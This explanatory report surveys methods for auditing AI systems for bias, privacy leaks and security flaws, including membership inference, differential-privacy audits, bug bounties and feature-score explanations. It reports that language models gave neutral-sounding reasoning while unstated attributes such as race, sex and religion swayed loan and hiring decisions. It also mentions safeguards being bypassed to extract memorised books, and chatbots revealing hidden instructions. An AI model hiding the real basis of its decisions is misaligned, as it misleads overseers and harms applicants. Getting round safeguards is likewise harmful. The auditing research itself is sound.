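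Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass a simple discrimination test while its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers and leave the rest unchanged. The credit results support the first point, since a test that stated the applicant's sex missed a gap that steering found in Llama. But the test that confirmed the gap, which used names, was also black-box. White-box access showed where to look, though a more imaginative outside auditor might have found the gap without it.

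They also argue that internal evidence can help show that a problem is absent. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to pander to the user's politics. This argument is weaker for bias because a model that reads CVs will almost always pick up sex or race from names, colleges and other proxies, so very few models would pass this test. Testing sensitivity is more useful, but it covers only the directions the auditor tried.

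The case for examining a model's internal workings is strongest when the auditor wants to know the cause of a gap. For example, Karvonen and Marks needed internal access to show that race helped explain the gap between colleges in their tests.

Cen and Alur's argument is strongest for audits of unequal outcomes. New York City's hiring law requires audits to calculate selection rates, and an auditor can estimate those by running a realistic sample of applicants through the system. Knowing the model's weights doesn't make the sample more realistic. Goyal, Cen and Ho's later findings, discussed above, support this.

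The same black-box test works on different systems and still works after a system is redesigned. For example, an auditor can send the same 1,000 applications to ten lenders and directly compare the gaps between groups. A steering audit needs a new vector for each model, and its scores depend on how the auditor scales that vector.

Cen and Alur are too optimistic in arguing that AI systems suit black-box audits because, unlike human recruiters, they will behave in the audit as they do in practice. That holds only if the provider doesn't alter the system's answers during the audit, a problem that Cen and Alur leave to future work. White-box access solves this problem only if the auditor can confirm that the model under examination is the one in use.

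Black-box access and good data are the sensible starting point for a bias audit. White-box access is most useful to add when a gap has no clear cause, or when a model makes serious decisions from free text that is full of proxies. Casper and colleagues described what white-box access would allow but gave no worked procedure for a bias audit. Cyberey and colleagues have since supplied one.

### What an internal audit requires

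An auditor first needs the model's weights, or a provider willing to run the auditor's code on them. All the internal results above come from models with public weights, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Karvonen and Marks could test commercial models such as GPT-4o from the outside, but they could neutralise race and gender only in models with public weights. It is therefore uncertain how well these methods work on the largest commercial models.

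Small models need only modest computing power. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics processor. The credit audit needed 11 values of λ for each of 1,000 applicants, or 11,000 short runs per vector. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* used a single older processor in an online notebook, while Ahsan and Wallace used two high-end ones. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2,000 gigabytes just to load, which would require a cluster of machines.

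Expertise is harder to find. Someone on the team must be able to intercept and alter activations, choose a layer and design controls. Someone else must know the subject area well enough to judge the texts and features. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes, and they had to relabel the features using medical text. They could use sparse autoencoders that Google had released for its Gemma models, whereas an auditor of another model might have to train them.

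Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors this access without letting the model leak:

- **Remote access.** The auditor sends code to the provider's servers and gets back the results. The auditor can first develop the code on a mock model and mock data.
- **On-site work.** The auditor uses the real model in a secure room at the provider's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
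- **Legal duties.** Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, make the auditor liable for leaks.

Remote access is cheaper but harder to design, because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A provider could also use that risk as an excuse to refuse awkward requests. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest having someone adjudicate when a provider objects. A bias auditor could often ask for less, such as only the decisions at each value of λ. The provider would then have to run the steering code itself, and the auditor would need some way to check that it had.

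## How detecting privacy leaks and security flaws differs

One case is often enough to prove a privacy leak or a security flaw. If the bank's chatbot tells one customer another customer's account number, it has a privacy leak. If a customer can talk it into approving a loan without the usual checks, it has a security flaw. But one loan refusal to a person from group B doesn't show whether the bank is biased, so an auditor has to compare it with other decisions.

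### Membership inference

Some privacy leaks are harder to spot than an account number in a model's output. Suppose a clinic trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV. Anyone who can show that a particular person's record was in the training data learns that the person has HIV, even if the model never outputs any of the record. Membership inference is a test of whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

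The simplest version relies on the fact that models tend to predict their own training text slightly better than other text:

1. The tester collects some records from the training data (members) and some similar records from elsewhere (non-members).
2. For each record, the tester measures how well the model predicts the text.
3. The tester labels a record a member if the score is above a threshold.
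4. The tester works out the true positive rate, which is the share of members labelled correctly, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members wrongly labelled as members.

A dull sentence is easy to predict whether or not it was in the training data, so better tests adjust for this. One of them, Zlib, compares the model's score with how far a compression program can shrink the text.

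In a stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the tester trains many reference models similar to the target, half with the record and half without, and checks which half the target resembles. Suppose the record scores 8 on average in models trained with it and 6 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the scores follow a bell curve, a score of 7.5 in the target model is 2.7 times as likely if the record was in its training data as if it wasn't.

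Most of these tests need slightly more than black-box access, because the tester has to see the probabilities behind the model's output. LiRA also takes a lot of computing power.

### Results for large language models

A fair test of membership inference needs members and non-members that are alike in every other way. Some reported successes came from data that didn't meet this requirement. One widely used collection took its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from those written after the start of 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers trained a simple program on the word counts of these articles, without access to the language model. The program identified 94.7% of the members with a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed for that collection. It was distinguishing old articles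 from new ones, and the attacks may have been doing much the same.

To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues used saved copies of models from partway through training. They took the members from text used earlier in the training run and the non-members from text used later. The developers had shuffled the text before training, so the two sets were alike and word counts could no longer separate them.

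Wang and colleagues then tried six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They measured success by the AUC, here the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.51, no better than guessing.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion weights and got somewhat better results. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, but much of this came from curated maths problems, which were unusually easy to detect. On text from the first and largest stage of training, Zlib, one of the best attacks overall, averaged only 0.59. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, the AUC of some attacks changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the margin by which the best attacks beat guessing.

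Weak attacks might explain these low scores. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA, a stronger attack. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. For one model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they halved the dataset and trained on it twice. A provider that adapts a model by training it several times on a small set of customer records therefore probably takes a larger risk.

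A model can still expose some members when the AUC is low, because the AUC is an average. A test that identifies 1% of members with near certainty would barely change the AUC, but it would matter a great deal to those people. Testers therefore also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

These results also limit what a bias auditor can learn without the provider's help. An auditor who suspects that a model learned stereotypes from a particular website can't reliably use membership inference to check whether a page from that site was in the training data.

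### Tests for memorised text

A more direct test gives the model the opening of a record and checks whether it produces the rest. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, ran this test with *canaries*, which are invented records that an auditor plants in the training data. They further trained a Google model on company emails containing 3,000 different canaries. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and compared its next 10 with the real ones, allowing for a few small differences.

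Some endings are easy to guess, such as the last words of "please let me know if you have any questions". Mitchell and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 3,000 similar records kept out of training. If a model completes 300 of the planted records and 6 of the others, memorisation probably explains about 294 of the 300.

Canaries expose no real person, so the auditor can inspect them freely and repeat them in the training data to see how repetition affects memorisation. They work best if they are unusual enough to stand out but still resemble the real data. Mitchell and colleagues produced theirs by turning up a language model's randomness and asking it to write emails. But the provider has to let the auditor add the canaries before training.

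Without canaries, testers can look for real text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. After they bypassed one model's safeguards, it sometimes output entire books nearly word for word.

A long passage reproduced exactly is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, but it doesn't show how the passage got there. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that some passages probably came from web pages that quoted the books. Similarly, a chatbot that reveals someone's phone number may have learned it from a public page rather than a confidential file.

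Failing to extract anything doesn't rule out a leak either. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily membership inference could identify it as training data, so a thorough audit should include both tests.

Providers sometimes protect privacy by releasing machine-written records in place of real ones. Mitchell and colleagues audited such data by training a second model on it and testing that model for canaries planted in the original data. This method detected traces too faint to see in any single record and was more sensitive than earlier methods. Bias auditors face a similar difficulty with traits that spread through harmless-looking text.

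### Auditing a differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a result. The earlier example added noise to published totals, but a provider can also use it in training, by capping each record's effect on the weights and adding random noise. The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

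P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how many times as likely a result can become because of one record. Delta (δ) is a small extra probability that allows for rare exceptions. If δ is zero, the 11% limit in the earlier example corresponds to an ε of 0.1. With an ε of 1, a result can become up to 2.7 times as likely, and with an ε of 8, nearly 3,000 times, which is a weak guarantee.

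An auditor can use membership inference to check the promise. Let S be all the results that lead the tester to label a record a member. If the record was in the training data, the probability of S is the true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition then gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

If the test catches half the members, wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) = ln 50, or about 3.9. With an ε of 2, a test with the same false positive rate could catch at most 7.4% of members, so a provider that promised 2 has broken its promise. A provider that promised 8 may have kept its promise, but the audit can't confirm it.

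These rates are estimates, so a careful auditor uses the lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and the upper limit for the false positive rate, as *SnapAudit* (2025) does. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, this lowers the bound in the example from 3.9 to about 3.2. With 100 of each, it falls to just under 2, which is no longer enough to catch the provider that promised 2. (These figures treat each canary as an independent test. If the auditor plants them all in one training run, they can affect one another, and the calculation has to allow for that.)

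The bound also depends on the strength of the attack. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of LiRA on image classifiers. The version with reference models trained both with and without each record gave an ε of 2.37. The other version, which needs less compute because it uses only models trained without the record, gave 1.11. *UniAud* (2025) reports that for models with a guaranteed ε of 4, the best earlier black-box audits gave bounds of about 1.3 and white-box audits about 2.2. A low figure may therefore mean that the model is private or that the auditor's attack was weak.

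According to NIST, differential privacy is relatively mature, but a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's guidance on judging claims that a system provides this kind of privacy.

### How security testers work

Vulnerability testing is a search for flaws in the software around a model. Testers check the software's components against lists of known flaws, read the code if they have it, and send unexpected inputs to see whether anything breaks. They usually have a clear rule to test against, such as "customers can see only their own accounts".

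Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, looks for inputs that make the model break its rules. A security tester may try 10,000 strange requests that no ordinary customer would send, and needs only one to work. A bias auditor studying how a bank treats its applicants instead needs realistic applications in realistic proportions.

This is why security testers often want more access. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks find rare failures more reliably, and that a model that withstands them offers stronger assurance. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from a US government agency, suggests that inputs and outputs may be enough to study discriminatory outcomes. One group that commented wanted auditors studying misuse of advanced AI to have the same access as someone who had stolen the model.

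A tester who finds a flaw usually follows *coordinated disclosure*. The tester reports the flaw privately to the provider, with instructions for reproducing it. The provider confirms and fixes it, and the two agree on when to publish the details so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before it is fixed.

Testing without permission can still bring legal trouble. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the federal anti-hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes an executive at HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, as saying that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

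In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a "safe harbor" meant to fill the gap. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers who test their AI systems in good faith, and to support them if someone else sues over authorised research. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbor wouldn't help someone who sent fictitious applications to a bank that hadn't adopted it.

### Rewards for finding flaws and bias

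Many companies pay outsiders to report security flaws through bug bounty programmes. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate programme for AI risks that aren't ordinary security flaws, such as text that hijacks a user's AI agent. Bias isn't among the listed categories. Other problems may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, but a gap in how a system treats different groups often has no such fix.

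Bounties can also attract too many reports. Google suspended its paid programme for open-source software after a flood of invalid AI-generated submissions (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). Google plans an update in early 2027. GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme after a similar flood (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). False reports of bias could take even more work to check, because the provider might have to run hundreds of paired tests to dismiss one.

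Some organisations have offered similar rewards for finding bias. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for such programmes in late 2024 and found five, all American. Their total prize money, where published, ranged from $7,000 to $24,000 per contest. OpenAI's top payment for one security flaw is about seven times the largest total. Kucenko and colleagues cite one explanation from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, that companies have weaker financial and regulatory reasons to pay for reports of bias.

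Twitter held the first bias bounty contest in 2021 and gave entrants the code and model behind its image-cropping tool. Twitter was still the only company in the survey that had run a bias bounty on its own AI system. The contest's scoring gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for bias against small groups.

The US Department of Defense later held a contest that required no coding. A security professional won it by showing, among other things, that a language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Across the contests, most winners had technical backgrounds, even though one purpose of bias bounties is to involve the people affected by bias.

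Humane Intelligence, a non-profit group, has continued to run contests. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) describes one with $10,000 in prizes that was due to run from August to October. The contest was about whether online maps were less complete for communities at high risk from climate change. Software gave each entry a scorecard comparing results between communities, but the scorecard didn't count towards the ranking.

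One proposal in the survey would make bias reports more like security flaw reports. The entrant submits a subgroup the model serves badly, along with a better model for that subgroup. At the bank, an entrant might show that the model is wrong about 30% of seasonal workers and that a replacement is wrong about only 20%. The bank checks this on data the entrant hasn't seen, then uses the replacement for seasonal workers. The report is easy to verify and comes with a fix. But the method can't help people who are missing from the data, and it doesn't settle a dispute over unequal approval rates, because it only reduces errors.

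### Five points of comparison

| | Bias | Privacy leak | Security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is one case enough?** | Usually not | Yes for exposed personal data, no for membership inference | Usually |
| **Is there an agreed specification?** | Several competing metrics | Confidentiality rules, or a promised ε and δ | Usually clear for software, less so for a model's answers |
| **What does the tester need?** | Realistic cases and often group labels | Known members and non-members, and often output probabilities | A working system; code or weights help |
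| **Can others reproduce and fix it?** | Needs similar cases and the same version; a fix may move the gap | Leaked text is easy to show but hard to remove from the weights | Often, with written steps and a patch |
| **Who finds it, and who hears about it?** | Statisticians, lawyers and subject experts; regulators, courts and the press | Privacy engineers and data protection officers; data protection authorities | Security engineers; company security teams and bounty platforms |

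The first row has exceptions in every column. If the bank's code subtracts 20 points from the score of every applicant over 60, that one line proves different treatment without a significance test. In membership inference, however, one correct guess proves almost nothing, because a coin toss would be right half the time.

Security findings can be statistical too, since an attack on a language model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. OpenAI's safety programme requires some attacks on its agents to work at least 50% of the time. If an attack works in 6 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so the tester needs many more attempts to be confident that the attack meets the requirement.

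Deciding what counts as a privacy or security failure can also take judgment, as it does for bias. Differential privacy has an exact definition, but someone still has to decide whether an ε of 2 or 8 is acceptable, much as a bias auditor has to choose a tolerable gap. "Don't produce harmful content" is as open to dispute as "treat applicants fairly". The difference from bias is greatest for ordinary software. Hardly anyone would argue that customers should be able to read each other's bank statements, whereas the two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed about what a fair score was.

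Fixes are also made and checked differently. After a security patch, an engineer can repeat the steps in the report to see whether the attack still works. A bias auditor has to recheck every group, because a fix for one can affect others. When Amsterdam corrected its welfare model for nationality, the gap between parents and other applicants widened. A provider can block a chatbot from printing memorised text, but the text stays in the model's weights, and Ahmed and colleagues showed that such safeguards can fail. Removing the text reliably may require retraining the model.

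Someone who finds a security flaw can often report it to a team whose job is to respond, but someone who finds bias in a lender's model may have to choose between a regulator, a lawyer and a journalist, each of whom will want different evidence.

### Where the aims conflict

Bias audits often need the personal data that privacy rules require organisations to limit or delete. NTIA gives the example of an audit of loan recommendations, which might require applicants' personal information. The EU's exception for sensitive data, described earlier, is meant to allow bias audits while protecting privacy.

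Protecting privacy during training can also make a model less fair. Differential privacy caps each record's influence and adds noise, so the model learns a pattern that appears in 50,000 records much more easily than one that appears in 50. If those 50 records are most of what the bank has on group B, the noise may hide the pattern, and errors for that group may rise. An auditor should therefore compare each group's error rate, as well as overall accuracy, with and without the privacy protection.

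Security controls can hinder outside tests for bias. The fictitious applications in a paired test look much like fraud. OpenAI's safety programme treats ways around its anti-automation controls as flaws to report and fix, but an outside auditor might need to get past similar controls to test a hiring website.

Users are safer from attackers if a security flaw stays secret until the provider fixes it. Secrecy about a biased lending model mainly protects the lender, because rejected applicants don't know they have grounds to complain. A bias auditor may still give the provider time to check the findings, as pymetrics was given, but has less reason to wait for a fix.

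### When one test reveals another problem

A privacy test can uncover bias if the auditor breaks down the results by group. Unusual records tend to be easier to identify, so Mitchell and colleagues made their canaries slightly odd. People in a small group may be easier to identify for the same reason.

Suppose a membership test has a false positive rate of 1% in both groups, but identifies 2% of members from group A and 8% of those from group B. If δ is negligible, the lower bound on ε is 0.7 for group A and 2.1 for group B. If group B makes up a tenth of the records, the combined bound is about 1.0, which hides the greater risk to group B. The auditor needs group labels to detect this difference, and enough records from each group to be sure that it isn't due to chance.

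A bias investigation can also uncover a privacy leak, as when Lighthouse Reports came across Rotterdam's training records. A security tester who gets a hiring chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions might find an instruction to prefer recent graduates. The disclosure would be a security flaw, and the instruction would be a lead for an auditor looking into age discrimination.

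## Whether explanations reveal bias

A provider that won't share its model may still explain the model's decisions. For a scoring model like the bank's, the explanation is usually a set of feature scores, which show how much each input raised or lowered the result. For a language model, it is usually the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. Both kinds of explanation can expose bias, but they can also omit the actual reason for a decision.

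### How feature scores work

Many feature scores are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For each player, the method averages how much the winnings change when that player joins, over every order in which the team could form. When the method is used to explain a model, the features are the players and the model's score is the winnings.

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and years in the current job. The average applicant scores 0.74, but one applicant scores 0.58 and the bank refuses the loan. To isolate the effect of income, the software keeps this applicant's income, replaces the years in the job with those of other applicants chosen at random, and averages the resulting scores.

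| What the software keeps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.74 |
| Income only | 0.70 |
| Years in job only | 0.68 |
| Both features | 0.58 |

If income comes first, it lowers the score by 0.04, and years in the job then lower it by another 0.12. If years in the job come first, they lower it by 0.06, and income then lowers it by another 0.10. The Shapley value of income is the average of −0.04 and −0.10, which is −0.07. For years in the job it is −0.09. The two values add up to −0.16, the full difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

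The general formula is:

φᵢ = (1 ÷ M!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features and M! is the number of possible orders. For each order, S is the set of features that come before feature i, and v(S) is the average score when the software keeps only the features in S. The sum covers every order. Ten features can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so software often uses a random sample of orders or a mathematical shortcut.

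### How a proxy carries the influence of a missing attribute

Suppose another lender's model never receives the applicant's group, but subtracts 0.10 from the score of anyone who lives in South rather than North. As in the earlier example, 70 of the 100 applicants in South belong to group B, and 70 of the 100 in North belong to group A. The rule lowers scores by an average of 0.07 in group B and 0.03 in group A, a gap of 0.04. But the Shapley value of group membership is zero for everyone, because changing a person's group doesn't change their score. An applicant from South sees only a value of −0.05 for the neighbourhood.

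A second version of the method fills in the missing features using only applicants who share the features it has kept. When it keeps only membership of group B, it uses the average loss for that group. This is 0.07, compared with 0.05 for all applicants, because most of group B lives in South. For a group B applicant in South, this version gives group membership a value of −0.01 and the neighbourhood −0.04. This reveals the connection between group and neighbourhood, but it also assigns influence to group membership, which the model never uses.

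Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two versions on a model that predicted whether people would die within five years. Body mass index, which wasn't one of the model's inputs, got no credit under the first version but some under the second, because it correlates with features the model did use. The researchers recommend the first version for explaining a loan refusal, since it shows applicants what they could change. The second is more useful to an auditor looking for proxies, so it helps to ask which version the provider used.

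A model's predictions can still differ widely between men and women when the Shapley value of sex is zero. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it so that sex had no influence on the output. The Shapley value of sex fell to zero, but the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the demographic parity gap between men and women shrank only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points. The retrained model relied instead on marital status and family relationship, whose categories include "husband" and "wife".

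If an explanation gives the protected attribute a value of zero, that would be reassuring if the other features were unrelated to the attribute. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that a zero value guarantees equal outcomes for a simple linear model with independent features. It also gives a counterexample in which the features are related, as they nearly always are in lending or hiring data.

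Begley and colleagues propose applying the Shapley method to the gap between groups instead of to individual scores. The values then add up to the demographic parity gap, so retraining can move the attribution from sex to marital status but can't reduce the total unless the gap shrinks. For the lender above, the neighbourhood would be assigned the full 0.04. An auditor needs group labels for this calculation and can use them to measure the gap directly, but the explanation also suggests where the gap comes from.

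Developers can make feature scores look fair while the model still discriminates, according to research cited in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

### Whether people notice an unfair model

People are better at spotting bias when the explanation names the protected attribute. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge loan applications with advice from a deliberately biased model. It predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time, an impact ratio of 0.67. The model used gender for some participants, while for others it used the applicant's university and marked down women's colleges. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each feature counted.

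When the chart listed gender, it made people more likely to call the model unfair, but it had no significant effect on their view of the model that used universities. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't. The researchers suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

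Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model was biased and told some which universities were women's colleges. Participants who had seen the charts for the university model then rated it as less fair and approved more women. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither a chart nor a warning, so the warning seems mainly to have undone the chart's effect.

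The design of a chart also affects how biased a model seems. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed charts explaining loan decisions to 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Adding figures for each feature's influence helped people understand a biased model and made them more likely to see it as biased. Making another chart more complex made the same model seem less biased. Both effects on perceived bias were small. Some participants also judged a corrected model discriminatory because sex and age appeared in the chart, so an explanation can cause false alarms as well as false reassurance.

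An explanation can mislead even when everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. They showed its predictions for eight candidates to 83 people. Some also saw its accuracy, 93.7%, which sounds high but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. One group saw further details, such as how each candidate's grades compared with other people's.

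People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Of the 28 who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out that the model used only those two features. Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out feature scores, which would have revealed this. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss what a model relies on when the provider chooses what to include in an explanation, but not that feature scores fail.

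Specialists can also miss misleading patterns that a model has learned. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether a practitioner could find such patterns using several types of explanation. As its title suggests, the explanations may not help a practitioner who doesn't already suspect the pattern.

A small study in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that some methods of scoring the words in a comment helped people judge whether a hate-speech detector was relying on racial stereotypes. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), which reports an earlier experiment with more than 160 people, found that some styles of explanation were better at exposing unfairness throughout a model and others at exposing unfair treatment in a particular case. An auditor may therefore need more than one style.

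In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision-Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) displayed a figure for the model's ethnic bias beside each recommendation. In mock parole cases, 48 non-experts made fairer decisions with this display than without any AI help, and marginally fairer ones than with recommendations alone. The study suggests that people respond well to a direct warning about bias, but the researchers generated the bias figures at random, and in real use someone would have to measure the bias first.

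### What a language model's reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can seem like better evidence than a chart, because the model writes out its reasons in plain language. But in the hiring tests described earlier, Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that race and sex had influenced. They had chosen those attributes in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search, so that it could also find influences nobody had thought to test. Their method needs only black-box access and works in five steps:

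1. **Propose attributes.** The software sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten clusters and shows three from each to a language model. That model lists attributes that might sway a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's answers.
2. **Write matched pairs.** A second language model writes two versions of each input, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. A third checks whether the versions also differ in other ways. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes.
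3. **Set aside what the model states openly.** If the tested model cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers, the software drops it.
4. **Test the rest in stages.** The first stage uses about 200 pairs, and later stages add more. At each stage, the software applies McNemar's test to the decisions. It also reads the reasoning in pairs where the decision changed, and drops any attribute cited in more than 30% of them.
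5. **Stop early where possible.** The software stops testing an attribute when the evidence is already very strong, or when the attribute has less than a 1% chance of becoming significant.

Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, so the method requires much stronger evidence in the early stages. It also divides the 5% significance level by the number of attributes tested, so with 50 attributes, each needs a p-value below 0.001. This is stricter than the correction in the pymetrics study, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Stopping early saved about a third of the queries.

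An explanation counts as citing a fact from the application if it calls the fact irrelevant, but not if it only repeats the fact. A model that claimed to ignore religion while acting on it could therefore escape detection.

### The influences that "Biases in the Blind Spot" found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B, and Gemma 3 27B. The table shows the influences that at least one model usually left out of its reasoning.

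| Task | Inputs | What the models favoured without saying so |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 CVs | Women (5 models), Black candidates (5), Spanish speakers (1) |
| Loan approval | 2,500 invented applications | Women (5), ethnic minorities (2), minority religions (1), good English (3), formal writing (2) |
| University admissions | 1,500 invented applications | Women (3), ethnic minorities (4) |

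Many of the 52 findings come from testing the same attribute in different ways, such as changing a first name or a pronoun. On average, the attribute shifted the approval rate by 3.4 percentage points, with a range from 1.5 to 6.0. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps, but often with models that answered without reasoning first. The new method also excludes influences that the models state openly, and those may be larger.

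Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions, but mentioned religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

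In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong when it described him as African American. A single pair could be due to chance, because the models' answers vary between runs. The evidence for a systematic effect comes from the full set of pairs, 1,490 for ethnicity and 2,500 for religion.

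Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute, whether or not it is unfair. Gemma 3 12B, for example, approved loan applications written in flawless English 3.5 percentage points more often than ones with grammatical errors. The method can't determine whether this shift is unfair. A lender might defend it as a preference for careful applicants, while a regulator might ask whether it disadvantages immigrants.

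The models did state many influences. Of the attributes that didn't become findings across six of the models, the software set aside 83% because the models had cited them, and the other 17% had no significant effect. In a follow-up test, good English raised a model's approval rate for job candidates by 21.5 points, far more than any of the unstated influences, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. But the software stopped testing an attribute once the model had cited it often enough, so many of the attributes in the 83% may have had no effect on the decisions, and the figure doesn't measure honesty.

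Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations were the most open about demographics. The model had no unstated influences in the admissions task, partly because its explanations discussed race and sex so freely, and in some cases it counted an applicant's background in their favour. A model with few unstated influences may therefore still be biased but disclose its biases in its explanations.

To see what the method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly and others openly. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. They also ran the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. All five runs found an influence of gender, but only two found an influence of minority ethnicity. An auditor should therefore repeat the search and add attributes suggested by people who know the field, because the software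 tests only proposed attributes.

### What an explanation can support

Sometimes an explanation is direct evidence of bias. If an auditor runs the first version of the Shapley method on the bank's actual model and sex has a clearly non-zero value, then the model uses sex. If a language model writes that an applicant's race counts in their favour, that is evidence of different treatment, though the auditor needs a paired test to show that race changed the decision.

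More often, an explanation suggests something to test. A large value for the applicant's university is a reason to check who attends the universities that lower an applicant's score. If a model's explanations describe the income of some applicants as doubtful but not others, the auditor can submit the same income under different names.

An explanation can't show that a system is unbiased. The system's decisions may differ between men and women even if the explanation gives sex zero weight or the stated reasoning covers only debts and income. To check, the auditor has to compare the decisions for men and women.

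## What auditors without machine-learning training can establish

Most people with a reason to check an AI system for bias can't train a model or read its activations. They include regulators, lawyers, journalists, employers who buy hiring software and the applicants it rejects. Whether that matters depends on the method, because machine learning is only one of the five kinds of expertise an audit draws on. The others are statistics, knowledge of the field (such as lending or medicine), law and programming.

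| Method | Statistics | Knowledge of the field | Law | Programming | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing recorded outcomes | Rates and a significance test | Which decision, cutoff and groups to compare | Which gaps matter | A spreadsheet is enough | None |
| Inferring missing group labels | Advanced | Whether the method suits local names and addresses | Whether the auditor may use sensitive data | Some | None |
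| Paired tests | McNemar's test | Realistic cases and signals | What counts as different treatment | None for a few dozen cases, some for thousands | None |
| Examining data and records | Sampling and counting | Whether the target fits the goal | How to obtain the records | Some, to search data or code | Some, to follow the training process |
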